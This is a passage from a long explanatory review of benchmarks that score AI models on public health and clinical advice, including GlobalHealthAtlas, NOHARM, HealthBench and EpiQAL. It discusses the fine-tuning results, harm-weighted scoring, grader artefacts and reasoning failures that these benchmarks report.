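Surprisingly, nearly all the models did better on academic questions than on popular ones. Yan and colleagues explain that the popular questions came from specific regulations, while the academic ones mostly tested inference about methods. For example, one "popular" question asks what counts as a complete smoking ban under WHO's tobacco treaty. The treaty's definition allows smoking in homes and long-term residential facilities, which few people would guess. A model has to know that definition to answer correctly, whereas it can work out an academic answer by logic.

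If this explanation is right, models already infer fairly well and mainly lack particular facts, which retrieval can supply. That would weaken the case for training them in reasoning. The wrong answers that the team analysed also suggest this. One question was which country in the Eastern Mediterranean region had the highest use of smokeless tobacco among boys aged 13 to 15. GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 Thinking and Public-Model all chose Pakistan, where such products are common. The survey figure was 6.4% for Pakistan and 9.4% for Qatar. Public-Model, which had trained on nearly 250,000 public health items, invented a figure of 60% for Pakistan.

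The evidence on this point is mixed, however. *EpiQAL* (Lau, He and colleagues, 2026) found that fifteen models did worst at multi-step inference.

### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a chosen set of examples. The team used LoRA, a method that takes little compute. It leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

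Yan and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, by 0.685 in the main ranking, from 5.934 to 6.619. In a separate comparison on 2,000 of the test questions, the same model's score rose by only 0.042, from 6.490 to 6.532.

The fine-tuned scores are close, so most of the discrepancy comes from the untuned model, which scored 0.56 higher in the smaller test. Chance can't explain a difference that large, because on a scale from 0 to 10, the standard error of an average over 2,000 questions (its typical chance variation) is at most about 0.11. The team probably ran or marked the untuned model differently in the two tests. One possibility, though only a guess, is that they switched on Qwen3's optional thinking mode for only one of them.

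The smaller test covered six models and also included two other public health sets and three medical ones. The last two columns here are averages of the changes on those outside sets:

| Model | GlobalHealthAtlas before | After | Other public health sets | Medical sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.77 | 6.38 | +0.26 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.49 | 6.53 | −0.20 | +0.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.13 | 6.56 | +0.27 | +0.45 |
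| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 | 6.11 | +1.45 | +0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.46 | 6.43 | +1.01 | +0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.47 | 6.76 | +1.26 | +1.32 |

The best support for this view comes from the two smaller Llama models, which improved by more than a point on public health questions from outside sources and by much less on medical ones. By contrast, Qwen3-8B, the basis of Public-Model, gained on all three medical sets but barely moved on one outside public health set and fell from 6.08 to 5.65 on the other. Yan and colleagues attribute such variations to differences between what the benchmarks score and what the training emphasises.

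Some of the improvement may have little to do with public health. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.3-70B scored no better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which would be surprising if the scores mainly reflected knowledge. After fine-tuning, all six models scored fairly similarly. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the first tenth of the training data produced more than 70% of the gain, and the remaining 220,000 or so items produced the rest.

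Fine-tuning most likely taught the models to set out their answers and reasoning in the form that the grader scores highly. The clearest sign is the effect on GPQA, a set of graduate questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Training on GlobalHealthAtlas raised Qwen3-8B's score there by 0.56, compared with 0.042 on public health questions in the smaller test. The model can't have learned much physics from WHO documents. A grader built on the same Qwen3-8B could also favour the wording of related models.

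Work at Boston University gives stronger evidence that training can add knowledge of a field. In *PandemIQ Llama*, Yang, Talaei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 508,924 documents about dangerous pathogens, mostly research papers, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about outbreak reports. It got 86.07% right, compared with 77.38% for a Llama of the same size that had only the fine-tuning and 79.21% for GPT-4o with instructions written for the task.

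The extra reading added 17 points when the fine-tuning adjusted few parameters, and under 9 points when it adjusted many. Public-Model had none of the extra reading and only the lightest form of fine-tuning that Yang and colleagues tried, so heavier training might have improved it more. But the Boston questions mostly ask which disease a report describes, where it broke out and how many people fell ill, so a model can do well on them and still give poor advice about what a city should do.

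### Paraphrased, noisy and translated questions

To see how models cope with less tidy questions, Yan and colleagues took 1,000 multiple-choice questions and altered them in three ways: they reworded them, added noise to the text, or translated them into another language. In this test a program checked only whether the model chose the right option:

| Model | Original | Reworded | Noisy | Translated |
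|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-Model | 87.3% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.4% | 83.9% | 77.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 82.7% | 77.1% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9% | 70.5% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.7% | 58.0% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.6% | 49.4% | 40.0% | 61.5% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that training on public health data makes models much more stable. Public-Model was far more stable than Llama, but so were the two Qwen models without the training, so most of the stability seems to come from Qwen3 itself. Fine-tuning added about two points on the original and reworded questions, nearly three on the translated ones and almost nothing on the noisy ones. With 1,000 questions, a difference of two points could be chance.

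Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 65% of the original questions right, 20 percentage points less than an untuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters. A difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain so large a gap, because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat Llama-3.1-8B on PubHealthBench.

This is conjecture, but the most likely cause is a fault in how the program read the answers. The models were told to answer multiple-choice questions with the letter alone, and a program designed to read one letter may misread a longer reply. In one of the team's published examples, Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning ends with option C, Canada, but the recorded answer is A. A change in the format of its replies would also explain the DeepSeek model's 16-point improvement after translation better than a change in its knowledge would.

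Some replies appear to be missing from the scores. Claude scored 64.69%, but a percentage of exactly 1,000 answers would have at most one decimal place, so the program must have scored a different number. Claude may also have run out of space while reasoning, before it gave a letter.

Claude may also have objected to some of the questions. The question writer had to leave out phrases such as "according to WHO", so an item may ask about a country's "most recent survey" without giving a date or source. A careful model might reply that the answer depends on the year, and the program would mark that wrong. Qwen models could also have an advantage if a Qwen model helped to write or filter the items. Someone with the raw replies could settle most of this by reading a hundred of the answers that counted against Claude.

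### Limits that the authors give

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a collection drawn mainly from WHO documents reflects the policies of international organisations and may overlook local conditions and traditional medical practices in the Global South. They mention reproductive health, immunisation and drug control as sensitive subjects on which a model may reproduce the values in its sources. A user asking what a particular district should do could get an answer better suited to an international plan than to the district's clinics.

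The collection is also uneven across languages, with English making up the largest share. According to the paper, access for speakers of less widely used languages remains a problem. GLM-4.7's average varied by about two points between its best and worst languages. The collection still covers more languages than most work in the field, since Tang and colleagues found that 80.7% of the papers they surveyed used only English data.

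The authors intend GlobalHealthAtlas for research evaluation only, and say that nobody should use it as a primary tool for clinical decisions. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the project's account, aerovane0, also warns against using the grader for medical advice or other high-stakes decisions (*GlobalHealthAtlas Public Evaluator*). The account released both the grader and the fine-tuned model (*GlobalHealthAtlas_Public_Model*) under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to build either into a public chatbot.

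## The view that answers should be judged by the harm they could cause

Suppose a parent in England asks three chatbots how long a child with measles must stay off school. The first says seven days after the rash appears, so the child misses three more days than official advice requires. The second says the child can go back once the fever has gone, which could put an infectious child in a classroom. The third correctly says four days but doesn't mention phoning the doctor's surgery before a visit, and the family ends up in a waiting room with babies too young for the vaccine. Someone marking only for accuracy would fail the first two answers equally and pass the third, even though the family who received it exposed babies to measles.

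People who judge answers by harm say that the score should depend on what could happen to those who rely on an answer, including because of something it left out. Accuracy scores give every error the same weight. Suppose one model makes five mistakes in 100 answers, each about as serious as a few extra days off school, while a second makes two that could each put someone in intensive care. Their accuracy scores are 95% and 98%, so the more dangerous model scores higher. If a severe error counts as much as 24 mild ones, as in the clinical benchmark NOHARM, the first model's errors add up to 5 and the second's to 48.

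This view conflicts with the UKHSA team's faithfulness rule, which would penalise a model for telling the family to phone ahead if the source passage covered only school attendance. Someone who judges answers by harm would still want the good documents and good reasoning that the other two views call for, but because they help prevent injury.

### How physicians rated harm in NOHARM

*First, do NOHARM* tests only clinical advice. Its cases began as questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. Physicians chose ten cases in each of ten specialties, including cardiology and infectious diseases, and changed details so that nobody could recognise the patients. The newest version also has 1,000 variants of these 100 cases, each of which changes something, such as the patient's medical history, that should not affect the advice.

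For each case, eight language models suggested good and bad things that a doctor might do. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 possible actions, or about 42 per case. Three of the study's 29 physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9:

| Rating | Should a doctor do it? | Harm if the model gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | Severe harm if omitted |
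| 8 | Yes | Moderate harm if omitted |
| 7 | Yes | Mild harm if omitted |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 3 | No | Mild harm if recommended |
| 2 | No | Moderate harm if recommended |
| 1 | No | Severe harm if recommended |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise the team lowered it by one level.

The models answered in their own words. An automatic grader, which agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another, picked out the actions in each answer and matched them to the rated list. The main score combines two fractions. Precision (*P*) is the share of the model's matched recommendations that the experts thought appropriate. Recall (*R*) is the share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. The team weighted mild, moderate and severe items 1, 8 and 24 in both fractions, and took their harmonic mean:

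$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a case has three appropriate actions, with weights of 24, 8 and 1, and one harmful action with a weight of 8. A model that recommends the two lesser appropriate actions and the harmful one has a recall of 9/33 and a precision of 9/17, which gives an F1 score of 36%. A model that recommends only the vital action, the one weighted 24, has a recall of 24/33 and perfect precision, which gives 84%. Without the weights, the first model would score 67% and the second 50%, so the model that missed the vital action would rank higher.

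### Severe harm and missing advice

The team also reported the share of cases in which following the answer could have caused severe harm. It tested 20 general models and four clinical tools that use retrieval, and the highest share was 24.6%. The lowest was 2.9%, for a clinical tool called LiSA, according to AMBOSS, the company that makes it. Recommending nothing scored 37%.

Doing nothing can't involve a harmful recommendation, so the 37% figure means that about 37 of the 100 cases must contain at least one action that all three physicians thought it severely harmful to skip. More than 80% of severe errors across the study were omissions. If that share held for the worst system, it missed at least one such action in about 20 of those 37 cases.

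Models also made harmful recommendations. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to the cancer drug nivolumab, with unstable blood pressure and low blood oxygen. Gemini 2.5 Pro described another dose as reasonable if she took other drugs first and received it slowly. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors in that answer.

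Strict marking explains some of the omissions, because the grader often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the task, and general models did best when a prompt asked for a complete answer. For the public, though, an implied precaution may be as bad as a missing one. A parent who reads "treat as suspected meningitis" may not know, as a doctor would, that the patient must go to hospital at once.

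*IatroBench* (2026), which scores the harm of missing advice from 0 to 4, includes scenarios on harm reduction, the branch of public health that tries to make risky behaviour, such as drug use, less dangerous. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 over nine of these, compared with 0.7 over ten time-critical scenarios. Claude Opus averaged 0.7 and 0.5. Most of these scenarios had only one response per model, so the averages are rough. But in one harm reduction scenario that the researchers ran five times, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2, while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. A model that is thorough in an emergency may leave out more advice on a sensitive subject, where saying little can look cautious.

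The ranking of systems also depends on the test. In NOHARM, the clinical tools beat the general models, which seems to support answering from retrieved documents. Vishwanath and colleagues found in *Nature Medicine* that general models beat clinical tools. GPT scored 88.0% on realistic health conversations, while the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 62.6% and 61.3%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The studies used different questions and may have tested different tools, so both results could be right. A hospital or health agency would be unwise to choose a tool based on one ranking.

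### Doctors, and models that check each other

The NOHARM team also gave six cases each to 101 American generalist physicians. For two cases, they could use only conventional resources, such as internet searches and medical references without AI. For another two, they had a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and for the other two they could use anything they liked. Physicians wrote better plans with the assistant than with conventional resources, but still scored lower than many of the AI systems alone.

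One reason is that physicians left many of the assistant's good suggestions out of their plans. Those who used it sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and the assistant. Some may have left out steps they considered too obvious to write down, and the grader would have marked these as omissions.

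Another model can also check the answer. The researchers tried letting a model revise its own work, letting a different model revise it, and letting one model merge several independent answers. Reviewing a different model's answer raised scores by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did. Teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing themselves, probably because the models made different mistakes. But the gains depended on a strong model going last, and a badly arranged team could do worse than a single model.

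An agency could use the same method to check public advice before releasing it. The method would be less effective at catching outdated guidance, because models from rival companies may have learned it from the same web pages.

### What a public health version would need

The NOHARM raters were told to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore costs and effects on the health system. A public health version would need a different list of actions, such as closing a school, issuing a boil-water notice or offering vaccine to the contacts of a case. Its raters would also have to consider how many people an error could affect.

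Suppose a city of 200,000 people floods, and a chatbot answering questions about tap water leaves out the advice to boil it. A healthy adult who drinks the water would probably have a few days of diarrhoea, which a physician might rate as mild, with a weight of 1. But if one resident in 20 falls ill, that is 10,000 people, including babies and frail older people who may need hospital treatment. A rating based on a typical patient would leave out both the number of people who fall ill and the more severe cases.

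Another problem is that the unanimity rule could make harm ratings too low. Three cardiologists can agree that missing a heart attack is severe, but experts rating advice on closing schools have to weigh infections against lost education. If one of three such experts puts more weight on education, the rule lowers the harm rating by a level, even if the other two are right.

Such ratings are also laborious to collect. NOHARM needed 12,747 of them for 100 cases, and a public health panel would have to repeat some of the work whenever the evidence changed. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes a less laborious method, in which a jury of language models rates each answer on seven dimensions, including psychological harm, economic harm and loss of autonomy. This covers some of what NOHARM leaves out, but it relies on models to identify the dangers in other models' answers.

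### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is closer than NOHARM to the way the public uses chatbots, because many of its conversations involve ordinary users. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes 5,000 conversations, some of which came from people looking for models' weaknesses. Physicians wrote the 48,562 marking criteria, nearly ten per conversation. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries.

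Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, according to TechRound, and a grader based on GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

The measles question can be scored again with invented criteria. An answer gets 10 points for giving the right number of days, 7 for saying to phone before visiting the surgery and 5 for listing the signs that need urgent care. It loses 10 for suggesting aspirin, which can cause a rare but life-threatening illness in children. An answer that does all four scores 12 out of 22, or 55%, while a short answer that gives only the right number of days scores 45%. The answer that could kill a child scores higher because its useful detail makes up for the aspirin. A safety constraint would fail it. NOHARM's main score allows a similar trade-off, so its separate rate of severe harm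 is more useful for judging safety.

HealthBench also measures how poorly a model does at its worst, since its answers to the same question can vary. The tester asks the model each question several times, keeps the lowest score for each, and averages these scores over all the questions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that performance fell by a third on this measure. The Decoder reported that, in the first results, newer models made fewer worst-case errors than older ones.

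This measure suits public advice because thousands of people may ask nearly the same question. If a model answers a question dangerously 1% of the time, a single test will almost certainly miss the problem. In 16 independent tries, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. If 1,000 people ask the question, about ten will get a dangerous answer.

The HealthBench results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are averages, with no worst-case score. These are the figures as corrected in September 2026, out of 100:

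| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (the best-validated criteria) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the main test it subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters, and the adjustment raised its score from 56.9 to 58.3. Penalizing length is reasonable for answers meant for the public, who may miss a vital warning in a long answer.

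OpenAI believes that leading models are close to the highest HealthBench score that inconsistent marking allows. It recommends the newer HealthBench Professional, on which scores rose by 12.9 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with 1.8 on the main test. But the newer test covers clinicians' work, so it is little help for studying advice to the public. The Consensus results show no progress, and a missed criterion there is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one physician's marking.

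### Harm to a whole population

NOHARM and HealthBench both score one answer at a time. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, looked at wider effects. They spoke with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public, mostly in small groups, about vaccines, opioid addiction or violence by a partner. Participants saw sample answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview, then listed what could go wrong for individuals, relationships, communities and society. The researchers sorted the replies into 11 types of risk:

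| Area | Types of risk |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Poor support in the conversation; reinforced biases and misconceptions; new barriers to seeking help |
| Human-centred care | Weaker trust and social support; missed chances to offer help; impersonal care |
| Information | Lower overall quality; weaker critical thinking; more unequal access and literacy |
| Accountability | Unclear regulation and guidance; breaches of privacy and security |

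One of the sample questions was whether a "toxic partner" could be nice for a long time. The answer was that such relationships can change if both people are committed, and it recommended open communication. Participants were alarmed that it included no question about abuse and no mention of the possibility, an omission that could leave someone in danger. Another answer, about long-term opioids for chronic pain, stressed the benefits and played down the risks. One professional thought it was the most positive account of the subject she had ever seen, but none of the public participants objected.

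All 20 participants lived in the United States, and they described risks they foresaw, so the taxonomy can't show how common each harm is. It is mainly useful as a list of risks that a benchmark may miss.

That list includes loss of trust. Participants feared that patients would doubt a doctor who contradicted a chatbot or seemed to rely on one. Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. Someone who learns that a chatbot quoted an agency's outdated advice on masks may ignore the agency's advice on vaccines, even though the agency had already corrected its mask advice.

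Another public health concern is that a model could mislead many people in the same way. Different doctors make different mistakes, so a patient who asks a second doctor has a fair chance of getting a better answer. A popular model may repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. Suppose that 1% of its answers are harmful. That could mean that every question has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, or that one question in 100 always gets one. The average score is the same in both cases, but if the question that always gets a harmful answer is how long to isolate with an infection, the mistake could affect the course of an outbreak.

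The 11 types do not include harm to third parties through infection, although one of the topics was vaccines. Suppose 1,000 people return to work while infectious because a chatbot told them they could. If each person infects 0.5 others on average, and those people do the same, the chain adds 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, or one extra case for each person misled. That makes 1,000 cases among people who never asked the chatbot anything. If each case infects 0.8 others, the total is 4,000. At 1 or more, the chain continues until immunity or new measures slow it. The same wrong answer can therefore do much more harm when the infection is spreading more easily.

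Harm may also fall unevenly. A public health director told Zhou and colleagues that she had tried to use language models to adapt health information for Spanish speakers who read at a fourth-grade level, but could not get usable text. An average can hide such a problem. If 90% of users get harmful answers 0.5% of the time and the other 10% get them 5.5% of the time, the overall rate is 1%, though the second group faces 11 times the risk. The figures also leave out people without a reliable phone or internet connection, who may be worse off if an agency replaces its helpline with a chatbot.

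### The arithmetic of scale

A rough sum shows why a low error rate may still matter. Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot a public health question, 1% of them get a harmful answer and 5% of those people act on it:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 5{,}000$$

All three numbers are assumptions, but some are easier to check than others. Ten million is about one in 30 of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each week, and the companies could work out the real number from their records. Researchers can estimate the share of harmful answers by testing models, provided they agree on what counts as harmful. NOHARM's rates of 2.9% to 24.6% can't be used to estimate that share, because they come from difficult cases that doctors had referred to specialists.

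The share of people who act on a bad answer is the least known of the three. A company can see the conversation but usually not what the person does next. Researchers can survey people, but people forget, and some would have done the same thing without the chatbot. In the cleanest experiment, researchers would give harmful advice to a random half of the participants and watch what happened, but no ethics committee would allow that outside a harmless simulation. The share must also vary with the advice, since skipping a vaccine takes no effort, while changing a family's diet takes months. If the share is 0.5%, the calculation gives 500 people, and if it is 50%, 50,000.

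The third number is even harder to estimate for omissions, because nobody can act on missing advice. The relevant figure is then the share of people who would have followed the advice if the model had given it. If only one family in ten would have phoned the surgery before visiting, including that advice prevents a tenth of the harm that a rater might expect.

Acting on bad advice doesn't always lead to injury. If one in 50 of the 5,000 people is harmed, that is 100 injuries, plus any infections they pass on. Five percent of the 9.9 million people who got harmless answers is 495,000, and some of them may have been vaccinated or screened because of what they read. Whether the chatbot does more good than harm depends on what all these people would have done without it.

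### Whether experts can rate harm in advance

The most serious objection to this view is that harm ratings are guesses about what readers would do. A physician who rates a missing warning as severe seems to assume that the reader would have heeded it. But in NOHARM's trial, even physicians ignored many of the assistant's good suggestions. The NOHARM team acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and came mainly from specialists at academic hospitals, and that the harm rates don't measure real injuries.

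The raters largely agreed, with all three scores within a three-point range for 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate actions. But specialists from similar hospitals could share a mistaken idea of how patients behave. The severity weights are also uncertain. The team chose 1, 8 and 24 partly because nearby values gave almost the same ranking of models. This shows that small changes to the weights barely affect the ranking, but not that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

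Defenders of the ratings can reply that raters only have to judge how bad the result would be if someone followed the advice, or went without it, and don't have to predict behaviour. A physician can know that aspirin is dangerous for a child with a viral illness without knowing how many parents would give it. Other researchers can then estimate how many people follow such advice. Accuracy scores also involve a guess, because they treat all errors as equally bad. That is plainly wrong when one error is advising aspirin for such a child and another is advising an extra day off school.

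This reply works well for physical injury but is much weaker when the harm is the reader's reaction. Suppose a parent asks about the measles vaccine, and a model lists every known side effect with the correct rates. The frankness may reassure some parents and lead others to cancel the appointment. A panel of physicians can't tell from the text which reaction would be more common. Researchers would have to show the answer to parents and count how many still have their children vaccinated.

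## Do models fail at reasoning about populations?

People who want answers tied to official guidance attribute models' wrong answers to missing facts, while people who want models trained in public health reasoning attribute the same answers to poor reasoning. If a model misjudges an outbreak because it doesn't know how many people in the district are vaccinated, a search system can supply the figure, but better retrieval won't help a model that has the figure and still draws the wrong conclusion. The gap between models' clinical and public health scores fits either explanation, so tests that give a model the facts and ask it to reason from them are more useful here.

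### Why questions about populations mislead

In the measles example, nearly half of the cases were vaccinated children even though the vaccine worked. With a weaker vaccine, that share can be well over half. Suppose 90% of a town of 1,000 people is vaccinated, and the vaccine cuts the risk of infection by 80%. If half of the 100 unvaccinated people fall ill, that is 50 cases. The 900 vaccinated people have a fifth of that risk, or 10%, so 90 of them fall ill. Vaccinated people make up 90 of the 140 cases, or 64%, even though the vaccine prevented 360 others.

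The infection rate cancels out, so the share of cases in vaccinated people depends only on coverage (*c*) and the effectiveness of the vaccine (*e*):

$$\text{share} = \frac{c(1-e)}{1-ce} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{1 - 0.72} = 0.64$$

With the same vaccine and 99% coverage, 95% of patients would be vaccinated. A rise in that share can therefore mean that more people have had the vaccine. The algebra is easy, but someone who asks "Why are most of the patients vaccinated?" rarely mentions coverage. The model has to identify coverage as the missing figure before it can search for it.

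Confounding occurs when two groups differ in something else that affects the outcome. Here is an invented winter in which older people were much more likely to have a flu vaccine:

| | Vaccinated: deaths / people | Unvaccinated: deaths / people |
|---|---|---|
| 65 and over | 240 / 8,000 (3%) | 100 / 2,000 (5%) |
| Under 65 | 6 / 2,000 (0.3%) | 40 / 8,000 (0.5%) |
| Everyone | 246 / 10,000 (2.5%) | 140 / 10,000 (1.4%) |

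In both age groups the vaccinated had a 40% lower death rate than the unvaccinated, yet their overall rate was much higher because most of them were old. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *RAudit* (2026) repeats an argument from epidemiology that models may memorise the names of variables without knowing how those variables are distributed, and so miss such reversals. In this example, a model could find the age mix through a search, but only if it searched for age data.

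Relative risks cause a different problem. They can make a tiny absolute difference sound large, as with the stroke drug described earlier. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* reports an experiment in which visitors to the BBC news website read a story linking eating mushrooms to a lower risk of mild cognitive impairment. Readers who saw only the relative risk got 97% of their estimates of the absolute risks wrong, and their errors were far larger than those of readers who had seen the absolute risks. A model that accurately repeats a relative risk from its source, without the absolute risks, will leave its readers just as confused.

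An effect found in one population can also be weaker in another. In an American trial of HIV drugs, combination therapy raised the share of patients who went two years without a serious event by 13 percentage points. When statisticians adjusted the result to match the US population with HIV, the gain was 10 points, according to *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025).

The average effect of drugs can differ between a trial and the wider population because the mix of patients differs. Suppose the drugs add 16 points for one group and 6 for another. If the first group makes up 70% of the trial but 40% of the wider population, the average gain is 13 points in the trial and 10 in the population. Adjusting for this difference works only if researchers measured the patient characteristics that matter, and no test can confirm that they did.

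### How the researchers built EpiQAL

The most direct test of such reasoning is EpiQAL, for which Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) gave models research articles and asked questions about them. They drew 500 articles at random from about 10,600 in *PLOS Neglected Tropical Diseases*, a journal that covers illnesses such as dengue, rabies and intestinal worms. A language model, Qwen3-30B, wrote three sets of multiple-choice questions:

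| Set | Questions | What models receive | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 475 | Full article | Which measure does WHO recommend for judging a deworming drug? |
| Multi-step inference | 478 | Full article | What most clearly separates dogs that survive rabies from dogs that die? |
| Conclusions | 479 | Article without its Discussion section | What did a drug do overall for macaques infected with Marburg virus? |

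Authors interpret their results in the Discussion section, so removing it stops a model from copying the conclusion. The wrong options are meant to be tempting. In the recall set, they are facts from the same article about another group or measurement. In the inference set, many reverse cause and effect or apply a sound conclusion to the wrong thing. In the conclusions set, some are ideas the authors only speculated about.

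A faculty member in biostatistics and epidemiology helped the team define 25 topics, from outbreak detection to forecasting, but the choice of journal largely determined which ones appeared in the questions. Animal hosts and insect carriers were the most common topic in the inference set, at 23%. Outbreak investigation and forecasting together accounted for fewer than ten questions in each of the recall and inference sets. Two of the three sample questions, those about dogs and macaques, concern laboratory experiments rather than the human populations a health department would ask about.

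Three models from different companies each checked every option three times, giving nine votes per option. The team kept an option if it had six or more votes for it and dropped it if it had four or fewer. If it had exactly five, a human reviewer decided. The models settled over 96% of options without human help.

The researchers also tried to make easy questions harder. When an inference or conclusions question was too easy for a group of four models, two of which had also checked the options, a program replaced a key term with a description. For example, "cutaneous leishmaniasis" became a skin disorder spread by sandflies. The program changed only 161 of the 478 inference questions, and 112 of those were still too easy after three rounds.

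Three computer science PhD students with biomedical training then scored 120 questions from 1 to 3, and the answers averaged at least 2.8 for correctness in each set. The epidemiology expert scored 30 of the same questions and nearly always agreed with them about which were acceptable. This agreement is reassuring, but the expert is also an author of the paper and scored only about 2% of the 1,432 questions.

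### The fall from recall to inference

The main score is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if the model picks every correct option and no others. These are the results for ten of the fifteen models. "Step by step" means the prompt told the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Recall | Inference | Inference, step by step | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
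| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 92.8% | 81.8% | 86.8% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking | 92.6% | 70.3% | 79.5% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 90.5% | 53.3% | 63.4% | 59.9% |
| Mistral-Large | 90.1% | 64.4% | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.2% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 31.8% | 66.5% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.9% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.6% | 22.2% | 53.1% | 21.3% |
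| Mistral-7B | 72.2% | 78.9% | 81.2% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.6% | 15.7% | 10.0% | 8.8% |

The fifteen models averaged 79% on recall, 55% on inference and 52% on conclusions. Wei and colleagues call multi-step inference the greatest challenge, but the models' average score was slightly lower on conclusions.

On EpiQAL, GPT-5 mini found stated facts nine times in ten but answered inference questions exactly right only about half the time. This drop appears at first to be strong evidence that models fail at reasoning, because they had the whole article in front of them, which is better than most search systems manage. Feldman and colleagues found that retrieved guidance raised most models close to 100% on multiple-choice questions, but the guidance stated the answers outright.

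### Models that chose the right answer and then another

Much of that fall comes from models selecting a wrong option along with the right one, which scored zero. Every question in the inference and conclusions sets has a single right answer, but the prompt said there might be one, several or none.

The paper's second score, F1, gives partial credit, which helps show how often a model picked the right option along with wrong ones. On a question with one right answer, a model gets two-thirds of a mark for picking it along with one wrong option, and nothing for missing it. GPT-4o mini scored 22% on exact match in the inference set but 65% on F1. The other 43 points must have come from inexact answers, worth at most two-thirds of a mark each, so at least 64% of its answers contained the right option and at least one wrong one. Including the exact matches, it picked the right option on at least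 86% of the questions.

The same sum gives at least 92% for GPT-5 mini and between about 82% and 85% for Mistral-7B, which had a much better exact-match score than the other two models.

This also helps to explain why Mistral-7B, an old model with seven billion parameters, came first on the conclusions set. It nearly always chose a single option. Mistral-Large included the right conclusion in at least 94% of its answers, compared with about 83% to 85% for Mistral-7B, but scored lower because it so often added another. Exact match is therefore a poor guide to which model reasons better, though these figures don't prove that Mistral-Large does, since a model that selects more options is bound to include the right one more often.

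Adding a wrong conclusion to a correct one is still a fault. Wei and colleagues point out that false positives can lead to unnecessary interventions, and a health officer who receives two explanations for an outbreak may act on the wrong one. But adding an extra conclusion is a different problem from failing to reach the correct one, and a clearer instruction may be enough to prevent the addition.

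### What step-by-step prompting changed

When models wrote out their reasoning, their average inference score rose from 55% to 64%. Llama-3.1-8B gained 35 points and GPT-4o mini gained 31. At least half of each gain must have come from no longer selecting extra options, because both models had already included the right option in their answers to about 85% or more of the questions. Stronger models gained less, and GPT-4.1 nano lost nearly four points.

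On the conclusions set, the average score rose by only two points, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 59.9% to 55.5%. Wei and colleagues suggest that a chain of reasoning can amplify errors when part of the evidence is missing.

Showing the models one solved question before the test helped even more consistently, raising inference scores for all 14 models tested this way. Llama-3.1-8B's score nearly doubled, to 61.6%. The solved question presumably had a single answer, like the rest of the set, so it may have taught the models to choose only one option. With both the example and step-by-step prompting, the best model in the study, DeepSeek-V3.2, did almost as well on inference (89.5%) as on recall (92.6%), and a gap that small could be chance with sets of this size.

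### The wrong options that deceived models

The team sorted the wrong options by type and counted how often models chose each one:

| Set | Most deceptive type | How often models chose it | Other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Similar wording, but one crucial detail is wrong | 16.8% | 8.0% to 9.4% |
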